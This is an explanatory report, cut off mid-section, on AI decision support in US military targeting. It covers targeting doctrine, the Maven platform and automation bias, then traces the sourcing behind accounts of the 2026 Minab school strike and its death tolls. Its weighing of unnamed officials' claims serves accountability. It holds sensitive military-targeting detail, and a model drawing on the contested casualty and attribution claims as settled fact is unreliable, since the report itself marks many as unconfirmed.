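# AI decision support in military targeting: overreliance, the Minab school strike and accountability

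## How does AI enter a decision to strike?

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, deciding how to attack it and checking the result. In the United States, the procedure predates today's AI. Analysts gather intelligence on a site, specialists pick a weapon, lawyers advise and a commander approves. Since 2017 the US military has been adding software, usually called AI decision support systems, that uses AI to gather, sort or recommend information for these people. A human still decides whether to attack, but the software affects what that person sees beforehand and how long they have to review it.

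On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air and missile campaign against Iran, US missiles struck a primary school in Minab. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review later told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was one of several causes. Judging that account requires knowing how a building becomes a target and where software is used in the process.

### From a building to an approved target

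The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out general US targeting doctrine in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) and the rules for protected sites in *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) refers to a July 2024 version of the no-strike rules, so individual provisions described here may have changed, though the outline probably has not.

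The file on a hypothetical missile depot, inside a walled compound on a coast, begins years before any war. Each regional headquarters, or combatant command, keeps a database of possible targets in its area. Analysts study satellite photographs, intercepted signals and other reports, then enter the depot in the targeting database, the official record of sites and their functions (the Modernized Integrated Database in the 2018 doctrine). The entry holds an identification number, coordinates and a five-digit code for what the site does (49610, for instance, covers civilian primary and secondary schools). The database replicates continuously among hundreds of nodes, so staff everywhere work from the same entry, even if it is wrong.

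The next step is target development, which establishes what the site is, whether US forces may lawfully attack it and how. Analysts assess how much the enemy's missile force depends on this depot and how quickly the enemy could replace it. They fill an electronic folder with imagery, descriptions, legal notes and exact aimpoints. Two checks follow. In vetting, intelligence agencies examine whether the site really does what the folder describes. Vetting is optional. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets that a commander considers at high risk of being mischaracterised or of also serving civilians, because the agencies could not vet every target. In validation, a board tests the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the target has not been vetted, the board depends heavily on the folder's description being correct.

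Staff also consult the no-strike list, the record of protected sites. Schools belong to its most sensitive category, along with hospitals, embassies and places of worship. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let commands start the list by having software pull every site in the database that carries a protected code. Staff then add to the result and verify it. Whenever the no-strike list or a target list changes, the command must compare them for conflicts. On a military base like the compound in the example, a clinic or school needs its own outline and its own record, and staff must assume that it serves a protected function unless they have confirmed otherwise.

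These rules are sensible, but they depend on the codes being correct. If analysts recorded a building as barracks and it has since become a clinic, the query will not return it. Comparing the lists will not reveal a conflict either, because both draw on the same database, so somebody has to notice the change and report it.

Choosing the weapon, which the military calls weaponeering, is largely calculation. A program takes the target's size, shape and hardness together with the weapon's angle and altitude, and returns the damage to expect. An estimate of civilian harm follows, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff organise around five questions:

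1. Have we positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method spare them and still do the job?
4. How many civilians would the attack probably kill or injure?
5. Is that harm excessive for the military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

For this estimate, staff should use imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 days with a waiver if intelligence shows no sign of change nearby. According to a footnote, this limit does not set a schedule for updating the database itself. A command can therefore have a recent image of a building but a years-old record of what the building is used for.

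Military lawyers should be available throughout. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions to make sure they strike only military objectives. Feasible means practicable given the information reasonably available. The law also forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive, and requires attackers to cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful.

The commander then approves, rejects or amends a prioritised list of targets. If the expected civilian harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Officials usually mean the commander's decision when they stress that people remain in charge, but the commander normally rules on the list after a briefing that summarises the plan, prepared by staff who have already condensed long folders into short ones.

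Units then plan the mission and confirm the target's identity before firing. After the strike, analysts estimate the physical damage, the weapon's performance and the harm to civilians, and recommend whether to attack again. Their reports can update the database automatically, which starts the next round of targeting.

### Planned and time-sensitive targets

The depot is a planned target, chosen through what doctrine calls deliberate targeting. For air operations, this planning traditionally follows a 72-hour timetable, which is too slow for a mobile launcher that appears on a drone feed at noon. For such targets the military uses dynamic targeting, a compressed sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) that usually runs within the current 24-hour period. A commander may designate some of these targets as time-sensitive, accepting a higher risk of error or civilian harm because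 they are so dangerous or fleeting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of diligence to planned and dynamic targets, but concede that staff may know less about a target they engage at short notice.

The usual argument for AI in targeting is speed, and it is strongest for mobile targets such as launchers. Staff can check a fixed building in peacetime and recheck it in the weeks before a campaign. The building's use can change, but a faster process does not by itself alert anyone to that.

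### Four kinds of tool

Armed forces have used decision software for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The program follows a rule that anyone can read, and the same input always gives the same output. AI-based systems instead extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and it is often hard to trace how an input leads to an output. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgment, when it may also weaken it.

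Image recognition, which labels and tracks objects in drone video or satellite pictures, was the first military use of the newer methods to become widely known. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that in 2024 evaluations by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the Pentagon's Maven system identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. That is the latest public figure, but the field changes quickly, so it is a weak guide to performance in 2026. A more basic limit is that recognising a truck or a radar dish is a different task from establishing what goes on inside a building.

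Data fusion merges radar, imagery, intercepted communications and database records into one picture, typically a map, so staff don't have to consult many separate systems. But old records can look as current as fresh sensor data when both appear on the same screen.

Ranking tools order possible targets by importance, or match each one with a weapon and a unit. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that a tool for prioritising targets influences which ones its user sees and concentrates on. It does so even when the user is free to overrule every item.

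Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can summarise reports, draft documents and turn a plain-language request into a list. Their characteristic fault is making up false statements that sound plausible. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark, HalluLens, on which leading models fabricated answers to roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Those questions test recall of training data. Summarising documents supplied to the model is easier, but there is no public data on how often models make mistakes at this in military use.

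### The difference from an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects a target and applies force without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI; some definitions include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision support by when they are used and how their mistakes lead to harm. Autonomous weapons operate only during a mission, whereas decision support can be used at almost any stage, from nominating targets to assessing damage. They thought its use in setting a campaign's overall aims was still more an aspiration than a reality in 2025. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier attacks unless something stops it, while the same mistake by a decision support system leads to harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it.

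A setting can determine whether a person or the system decides to fire. The US Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator makes that decision, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. No comparable setting is on record for Maven, but in 2026 a former senior defence official told the news site DefenseScoop about a related worry, that the military could start "doing targeting off of it" rather than having the platform come up with targets and pass them to humans for review, as it had until then.

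### Maven

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main targeting and intelligence platform. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to have software detect and track objects in surveillance footage. Google, an early contractor, announced in 2018 that it would not renew its contract after employees protested. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, still identifies the project by "the 2018 Google walkouts". The data-analysis company Palantir later built the current platform, which also hosts AI models from other firms. "Maven" therefore refers to a shared interface for many tools, only some of which are AI.

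Maven spread quickly. The Pentagon awarded a five-year contract worth $480 million in May 2024 and raised its ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion a year later, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026). (CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect all its sensors, weapons and commanders.) By March 2026 every combatant command used Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In September a Pentagon official put the number of users above 100,000 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier data systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026).

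On 9 March 2026, nine days into the Iran campaign, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, the Pentagon's term for a permanent programme with its own budget line. He set a deadline of the end of September, but there is no public confirmation that the Pentagon met it. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that the armed services do not really begin organising training and maintenance until a system has this status, and that Maven lacked formalised training for that reason. The Army did hold some classes, including one it photographed eight days before the war, but when the campaign began, Maven was in use across US commands without a settled training programme.

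Maven's role in a strike is only partly public. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) summarises the best evidence, an on-record talk on 12 March 2026 by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley said that Maven combines sensor data into a common picture, identifies the unit best placed to strike a given target, and generates courses of action that include the munition and the direction of attack. He said a commander can go from identifying a target to acting on it "all from one system". Stanley was speaking at Palantir's own conference, so he was probably describing what Maven can do at its best.

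The evidence for the reported role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is weaker. Klare writes that developers merged it with Maven in late 2024, and that the combined system can list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and, after a strike, use the damage reports to produce a new list. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Neither source names an official who confirmed this, and RUSI attributes Claude's use to press reporting. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has publicly acknowledged "a variety of advanced AI tools" that sift data, and said that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from military work in a dispute over limits on the model's use, and has turned to other suppliers.

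| Step | What AI can do there | Public basis for Maven doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting intelligence | Detect objects, merge sensor feeds | Documented: the project's original purpose, and Stanley's talk |
| Listing and ranking targets | Sort sites by type and importance | Reported by Klare and Kane and Chaudhry, with no named official |
| No-strike check | Flag protected sites near a target | Absent from the functions that Klare reports; the 2015 rules describe ordinary database queries and map overlays |
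| Choosing weapon and unit | Propose munition, approach and unit | Documented: Stanley's talk |
| Estimating civilian harm | Model damage around an aimpoint | Listed by RUSI among the platform's AI-enabled tasks, with no named official |
| Legal review and approval | Summarise or draft papers | Inference from what language models can do; Cooper says humans decide |
| Assessment after the strike | Read damage reports, suggest new targets | Reported by Klare and listed by RUSI, with no named official |

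The table has the weakest evidence in the rows that matter most for a school. Officials have talked freely about finding targets and pairing them with weapons, but have given far less detail on how, or whether, the platform helps anyone notice that a site is protected.

Even the best-known number needs care, because sources differ on what the AI did. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that the US and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Kane and Chaudhry write that the AI generated the targets, which is a much stronger claim. Combatant commands prepare target folders years ahead for use in an opening salvo, and it is not public how many of the thousand were old entries that the software merely sorted and how many were new. If staff had first seen every target that day, they could not have reviewed them seriously,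 since a thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. The gain in speed is easier to believe. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reports that with Maven the 18th Airborne Corps did with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries currently use such systems "primarily to maximize operational efficiency", which in practice means producing as many high-value targets as possible.

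### Automation bias and overreliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the lack of one, instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists call the resulting errors errors of commission and errors of omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission if the software recommends the clinic in the example compound as a missile store and the reviewer approves it despite having a recent photograph on the desk. An error of omission can occur if the software recommends the real depot next door and displays no warning about the clinic, because the database still lists the clinic as barracks. The reviewer assumes that nothing protected is nearby and does not look. Every output on the screen may match the data in this case, but the reviewer has still failed to check for what the data lacks. Much public discussion concerns errors of commission, but stale records lead more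 naturally to errors of omission.

Overreliance, the broader term, means trusting a system more than its reliability or design justifies, and an organisation can do this as well as a person. A headquarters that cuts its reviewers or shortens their time because it assumes the software will catch protected sites is overrelying on it, even if every remaining reviewer is alert and sceptical. The danger was known before language models arrived. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned against the "temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise". They gave the example of weather data, which can pass from machine to machine until it reaches a planner who does not know whether a forecaster ever reviewed it or whether it has expired. The code that marks a building as a barracks or a school can reach a planner in the same way.

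## What happened at Minab, and what has the Pentagon acknowledged?

US missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on the morning of 28 February 2026. Officials later told Bloomberg that US databases still listed the school as a military facility at the time. The main facts of the strike are now fairly well established. What the Pentagon has admitted is less clear, because most public information about the causes comes from unnamed officials, and headlines have often presented their remarks as the Pentagon's own position.

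### The strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from Iran's regular army. Chennamkulath (2026) writes in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, an explainer based largely on Bloomberg's reporting, that walls and separate entrances had since cut the school off from the military area, and that a playground and sports markings had been visible for years. According to Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, the intended target appears to have been a naval base across from the school.

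The attack came on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Erfan writes that two Tomahawk missiles struck the school and its grounds, and that only a few children in the prayer room survived, pulled from the rubble by rescuers. The Associated Press (2026), which reconstructed the morning from video, human rights reports and interviews, refers more cautiously to "at least one U.S. missile". Common Dreams reports 95 wounded, so many people at the site must have survived.

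An early sign of US responsibility was the type of missile used nearby. On 8 March the open-source research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, as ProPublica reported. The Tomahawk is a long-range cruise missile that US ships and submarines launch, and neither Iran nor Israel is known to have any. The video does not prove that a Tomahawk also hit the school, but if someone else hit it, two parties must have struck adjoining plots of land. President Donald Trump blamed Iran but offered no evidence. In testimony to Congress in May, the head of US Central Command matched the school strike with a US attack. A United Nations mission has also attributed the strike to the United States and found grounds to believe it was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

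The two governments still disagree about what the site was. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command told Congress that "the school itself is located on an active IRGC cruise missile base". Iran's foreign ministry spokesperson, Esmaeil Baghaei, called the US claims a "baseless fabrication", The Jerusalem Post reported. Cooper's description may fit the compound as a whole, but it fits less well with the walls and separate entrances that Chennamkulath describes. Even an active base next door would not make a working school a military objective.

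### How many people died

Published death tolls differ by more than twenty. The lower ones include the UN mission's count and an Iranian state media breakdown reported by AFP on Al-Monitor (2026). Higher figures appeared in March in an NPR report on Michigan Public's site (2026) and in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Two of the highest come from a Reuters report by Stewart and Zengerle (2026) and a letter by US senators published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief* gives by far the largest number of children killed.

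| Total dead | Children among them | Origin of the figure | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 120 (73 boys, 47 girls) | Iranian state media | Al-Monitor, May |
| 156 | 120 | Not stated | O'Connor, November |
| 157 | Not stated | UN mission | EconoTimes, October |
| More than 150 | At least 123 | Bloomberg's investigation, for the children | Erfan, September |
| At least 165 | "Many" | Not stated | Michigan Public, March |
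| At least 168 | Most of them | Iran | Chatham House, March |
| 168 children, plus teachers and parents | 168 | Iranian sources | The Yeshiva World, May |
| More than 175 | Not stated | Iranian officials | Stewart and Zengerle, May |
| At least 175 | About 120 | "Reportedly" | Office of Senator Schiff, July |

The state media breakdown is the easiest to examine because it also lists the adults. It counts 120 children, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver and one other person, for a total of 155. More boys than girls are among the dead it lists, so the usual press description, "girls' school", is misleading.

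The total of 175 is harder to reconcile with about 120 children, because it would mean that some 55 adults died, twenty more than the state media listed. The figure of 168 may have changed meaning as it was repeated: in March it was Iran's total for everyone killed, but by May it was being given as the number of children. Most of the sources that count children separately give between 120 and 123, so there is more agreement on the children than the table first suggests.

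Whichever total is right, the strike is among the worst of its kind. The senators wrote that, if the reported toll was true, the strike would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991. O'Connor compares it to an incident in 1988, when the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

### What officials have said on the record

Central Command was open about its use of AI from the first week. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), published on 5 March, reports the command's statement that US forces were using a range of AI tools to manage enormous amounts of data. The command was describing the campaign in general, and it was much slower to discuss the school strike.

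On 7 March, a week after the school was struck, Trump told reporters aboard Air Force One that the strike was "done by Iran". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, standing next to him, neither repeated nor corrected the accusation, but said that the matter was under investigation. That has remained the Pentagon's formal position.

Four days later, on 11 March, Cooper said in a video message that AI tools sift data while humans make the final decisions. The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war* reported the message together with the school strike, but Cooper's remarks were about how US forces were fighting the war. He did not mention Minab or say whether any AI tool had handled the file on the school. Senate Democrats had already written to Hegseth to ask whether one had, and Chatham House noted later in March that this was still unconfirmed. Pentagon officials later faced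 questions about whether tools such as Maven had identified the school as a target, according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline reposted.

Cooper testified twice within a week in May. At a Senate hearing on 14 May, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked him about press reports that the United States had bombed 22 schools. Cooper replied that nothing had corroborated the reports, and that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" used against Iran. Northwestern University's Medill news service reported that he saw "no way" to corroborate the claims about other schools and medical facilities, and that his command had not investigated any other allegation of civilian harm.

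The following Tuesday, 19 May, he told a House committee that he and his staff had spent the weekend on the 39 incidents in a *New York Times* article, which covered 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities. The Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* quotes him as saying that "only one of them correlated with a U.S. strike", the one at Minab. He said the other 38 "did not involve U.S. munitions".

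This is the closest thing to an official admission of responsibility. If the other 38 differed from Minab in that no US munitions were involved, the natural inference is that US munitions were involved at Minab, though Cooper did not draw it himself. That contrast makes it difficult to read "correlated", an evasive word, as meaning only that a US strike took place nearby at about the same time. When Representative Sara Jacobs asked whether he could confirm a report that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States at fault, he neither confirmed nor denied it, according to News Times (2026). He said that he had immediately ordered a more comprehensive investigation under outside leadership and that it was nearing its end.

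According to a CNN story carried by KEYT, Pentagon officials have said they gave the internal investigation of the strike to a general from outside Central Command, whom they have not named, and members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the findings in April. In July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press reported that the administration had still not directly accepted blame.

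None of the on-record statements, from March to May, gives AI any part in causing the deaths at Minab.

### What unnamed officials said in March

Officials speaking anonymously were much more forthcoming from early on. Reuters was the first to report that an initial military investigation had found US forces likely responsible. On 11 March, the day of Cooper's video message, the *New York Times* reported a preliminary finding that the United States was at fault and that outdated targeting data might explain the strike. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting confirmed to the Washington Post (2026) that the initial inquiry appeared to point to the US military. The newspaper attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. A US official who was not authorised to speak publicly told NPR that a preliminary assessment had determined that the US was at fault,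 and that a formal investigation would interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike.

These reports agree on who fired the missile. They are probably not fully independent, since all of them may trace back to the same short assessment, but several newsrooms confirmed it with their own sources, and Cooper's testimony in May fits what those sources said. The reports were more tentative about the cause. Gizmodo, summarising the *Times* in *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*, wrote that the investigation would "likely" blame outdated information. Human Rights Watch (2026) called on 12 March for those responsible to be held accountable, but it too used "if" when describing the cause.

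These March accounts of the preliminary finding hardly mention AI, and some sources rejected it as an explanation. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that month, citing its own unnamed sources, that people had caused the error, and concluded that the early speculation about AI had been wrong.

The Associated Press's source, a US official with knowledge of the situation, said that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September said that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, understandably led with this point, because it means that parts of the Pentagon knew of US responsibility about a week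 before Trump blamed Iran. It is not clear from these accounts whether anyone had told Trump.

### The September account and its wording

The claim that overreliance on AI helped cause the strike was public by 19 September 2026, when other outlets began to summarise a Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in the internal review, which the Pentagon had not released. According to Erfan's summary, they said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and "an overreliance on artificial intelligence" had contributed to the strike. People who say that the Pentagon has acknowledged AI's role at Minab are usually referring to these officials' account.

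The officials' account is not an acknowledgement by the Pentagon. They spoke anonymously to reporters about a document that their department was withholding. Asked about the account, a Pentagon spokesperson neither disputed nor confirmed it, saying that the incident remained under investigation and declining to comment further. Erfan's headline, "Pentagon Blames AI", therefore overstates the position of both the department and the officials, who named AI as one cause among several. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) has a more accurate headline, which leaves AI out, but it also presents the causes as what Pentagon investigators "found", as if their findings were public.

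The exact wording is also uncertain. "Overreliance" in Erfan's text is a paraphrase, without quotation marks or a named speaker. Chennamkulath, working from the same Bloomberg article, writes of "heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems", and Outlook India of "reliance on AI-assisted targeting". Heavy reliance means that the staff used the software a lot, which could be reasonable if it was good at the task, whereas overreliance implies that their trust was misplaced. O'Connor, writing in November, also uses the stronger term, but this doesn't corroborate it, since later writers may all be following one article. Only the text of the review could show which judgment the investigators reached.

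One detail in the September account does favour the stronger reading. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence in the Minab file, and it did not. If they were counting on a check that Maven was not built to perform, they had misunderstood the tool, and this was overreliance in the strict sense and an error of omission. Palantir's reply to Bloomberg is consistent with this, though a supplier has an obvious interest in saying that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

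The officials had worked on the review, so they were better placed than most of the people quoted in March to know what it contained. But they also chose what to pass on, and anyone unhappy with the staffing cuts or the delay in publishing would have had a motive to stress some findings over others. Other sources support parts of their account. Several news organisations had reported the outdated intelligence in March, Cooper publicly confirmed the cuts to his command's civilian harm team at the Senate hearing, and commercial satellite images show the school's walls and playground. The part about AI has no comparable support, so that is where the public depends most on the officials' word.

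Semafor's report in March seems to contradict Bloomberg's sources, since Semafor's sources blamed humans and not AI. But overreliance is a human failing, so both could be right if no algorithm went wrong and people relied on the software too much. The accounts of what Maven did with the site are harder to reconcile. EconoTimes writes that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported on 22 September that Pentagon officials stress that the platform does not independently select or remove targets. Strictly, both can be true, because a recommendation is not a selection if a person has to approve it. But the officials address only who made the decision, which few people dispute, and not what the software presented to the people making it.

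The same article, again drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the platform since the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The changes suggest that the military saw a gap worth closing, but they do not show that the gap caused the deaths, since an organisation under this much scrutiny would have good reason to add such a check anyway.

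### The position since September

No one authorized to speak for the Pentagon has confirmed the account since then. In October Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be released until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. On 23 October David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said at a conference in India that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. Petraeus no longer holds any office, so his remark does not officially confirm either point. On 26 November, after the elections, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had yet to release its findings.

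## What went wrong, and how much of it was due to AI?

By almost every account, US forces struck the school because an official record still listed its building as military. The record had been out of date for about ten years, during which several people had a chance to correct or question it. Satellite images confirm how the site changed, but most accounts of the later steps come from unnamed officials, and the claims about AI have the least support. Some officials say staff relied on an AI tool to catch the error, but nobody has shown that such a tool made the error in the first place.

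### A school next to a base

In 2013 the school building and the naval base still stood in one compound. The New York Times (2026) reports that the fence between them went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that the wall was in place from 2015 and the separate entrances by early 2016. According to Erfan's summary, Bloomberg's investigation found that the work was finished by 2017. These dates don't really conflict, since satellite photographs taken months apart can only show that a change happened sometime between them.

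The building's new use was visible from above. Besides the playground and sports markings, the Times found that watchtowers near the building were gone, three public entrances had opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children in the schoolyard, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), an account of a CNN report of 7 July. Any photograph from that month would have been less than 90 days old on the day of the strike, which is recent enough under the 2015 rules to use in estimating civilian harm. Nobody has said publicly whether US targeting staff had such an image or looked at one.

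The school was also easy to find online. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes the school's website, and Semafor notes that Iranian business listings included the school. But a web search helps only if an analyst already doubts a building's label or a program looks up every set of coordinates.

### The label in the database

Eleven days after the strike, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told the Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees the targeting database, had supplied "target coding" that labelled the school building as a military target. They said officers at Central Command then used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, gave much the same account from two sources briefed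 on the findings, and two sources told Reuters (2026) that out-of-date intelligence appeared to have played a part. The only on-the-record comment is from Trump, who said in July that "it is possible" that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces had led to the strike, but doubted that there could ever be a conclusive report.

The sources agree less about what the building was supposed to be. One person told the Post that the military had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area, and a third recalled "some confusion" about why the building was on the list. Harici describes an old record for the base next door, not for the school. How the error could have been corrected depends on whether the school building had its own entry. If it did, changing a single code might have removed it from the target list. If one entry covered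 the whole compound, somebody would have had to redraw the compound's outline and create a new record for the school.

The damage suggests that planners aimed at individual buildings, including the school, although a stray missile is possible. Reuters reports signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres that includes the destroyed school.

Every entry in the database has an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told the Post that either Central Command's intelligence staff or the DIA was probably responsible for this one. According to the Times, Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. A naval compound in a small southern town was therefore unlikely to get regular attention until the navy became a main target of the war.

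Sources also disagree about how old the intelligence was. Harici says the record was more than ten years old. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Times report that the imagery was seven years old. Both can be right, because a record and the picture attached to it may have different dates. But if the imagery did date from about 2019, it already showed the wall, the entrances and the playground. In that case, someone on the staff had a picture of a school and either did not examine it or did not recognise what it showed.

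### The 2019 note

The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times article on the investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official targeting database. People reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database. The DIA did not directly address the flaws when Bloomberg asked about them, and no named official has confirmed that the analyst's note exists.

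The content of the analyst's note is also uncertain. The Decoder's headline describes a note "saying one was a school", but the article says only that the analyst flagged changes. A note about a new wall would have given a colleague a reason to look again, while one identifying a primary school would have been a reason to recode the site that day. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) doesn't mention the analyst and says a "surveillance tool" picked up the changes, which is probably a loose paraphrase. If that were literally true, software would have detected the error years before the strike and people would have failed to pass the result on.

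The official database, usually called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people entering data by hand. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The DIA has been building a replacement with AI functions, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* (2024) reported an expected delay of about a year. By the summer of 2026, press accounts said the transition was years behind schedule and official target data still depended on MIDB.

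The US government already knew about these problems. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in the system. In the mid-2010s, some US target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. Minab's record was therefore fairly typical, and other entries on the same list may have been just as out of date.

The evidence does not quite support the conclusion that the military had too little AI in its database and too much in its targeting. No public account explains whether MARS would have connected to the tool in which the analyst wrote the note. A modern database that imported the old entry unchanged would also have displayed the same wrong label.

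### The rush before the war

The CNN report of 7 July, based on three unnamed sources, is the main account of the last weeks before the war. Pentagon leaders kept pressing subordinate officers to supply targets quickly, according to *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a summary by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Analysts had thousands of records to update and could not finish. They began with missile launch sites, aircraft and other mobile threats to US forces, and left fixed sites for later. The Post reports that planners meanwhile added hundreds of new locations to the target set, though nobody has said whether the school was one of them.

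It was reasonable for the analysts to check launchers before buildings, since a launcher moves and can kill soldiers, while a building on a naval base usually keeps the same use. But delaying the check on a building is safe only if commanders also delay the strike on it, and at Minab they apparently went ahead with the strike before the check was done.

According to the same sources, both MIDB and MARS displayed warnings that the information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. The targets "needed to be re-vetted" (CNN, quoted in Common Dreams). A senior officer had to approve each target before it could go on a strike list, and senior commanders bypassed the warnings for the sake of "expediency". Two of the sources said that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike on the school. Cohen repeated this claim nine days later in *US military hasn't conducted standard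 review of intelligence*.

This is serious evidence of a human decision, but it all comes from one CNN report, which Harici, Xinhua, The New Arab and Common Dreams retell without independently confirming it. The accounts also leave out how many records carried a warning. If most did, a commander would have seen the same message next to almost every old target, and nothing would have singled out the school. A warning about age means that nobody has checked a site recently, so a commander could not have learned from it that the site had a playground.

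Someone may still have checked the site in the two days before the strike. Semafor reports that human reviewers usually review targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and anything odd goes to software that compares images pixel by pixel for changes. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether the optional vetting took place. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. But three people who know the process told the Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting because of the operation's speed and scale. The public evidence does not show whether vetting failed or never happened.

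### What Maven did, and what staff expected of it

The school separated from the base between 2013 and 2017, and its wrongly labelled record reportedly dates from before 2016. Project Maven began only in 2017, so if the sources are right about the record's age, AI cannot have been the origin of the error. AI could still have affected what happened to the record afterwards.

It is unknown whether any AI tool nominated the school as a target. The Post reports that Maven suggested targets, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance during planning, but this describes the operation as a whole. A former senior defence official cautioned the newspaper against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved in the school strike, and said it would be surprising if the facility "wasn't already on a target list". The Times's sources attribute the coordinates to officers at Central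 Command and say that Claude does not directly create targets, though it works with Maven to identify points of interest.

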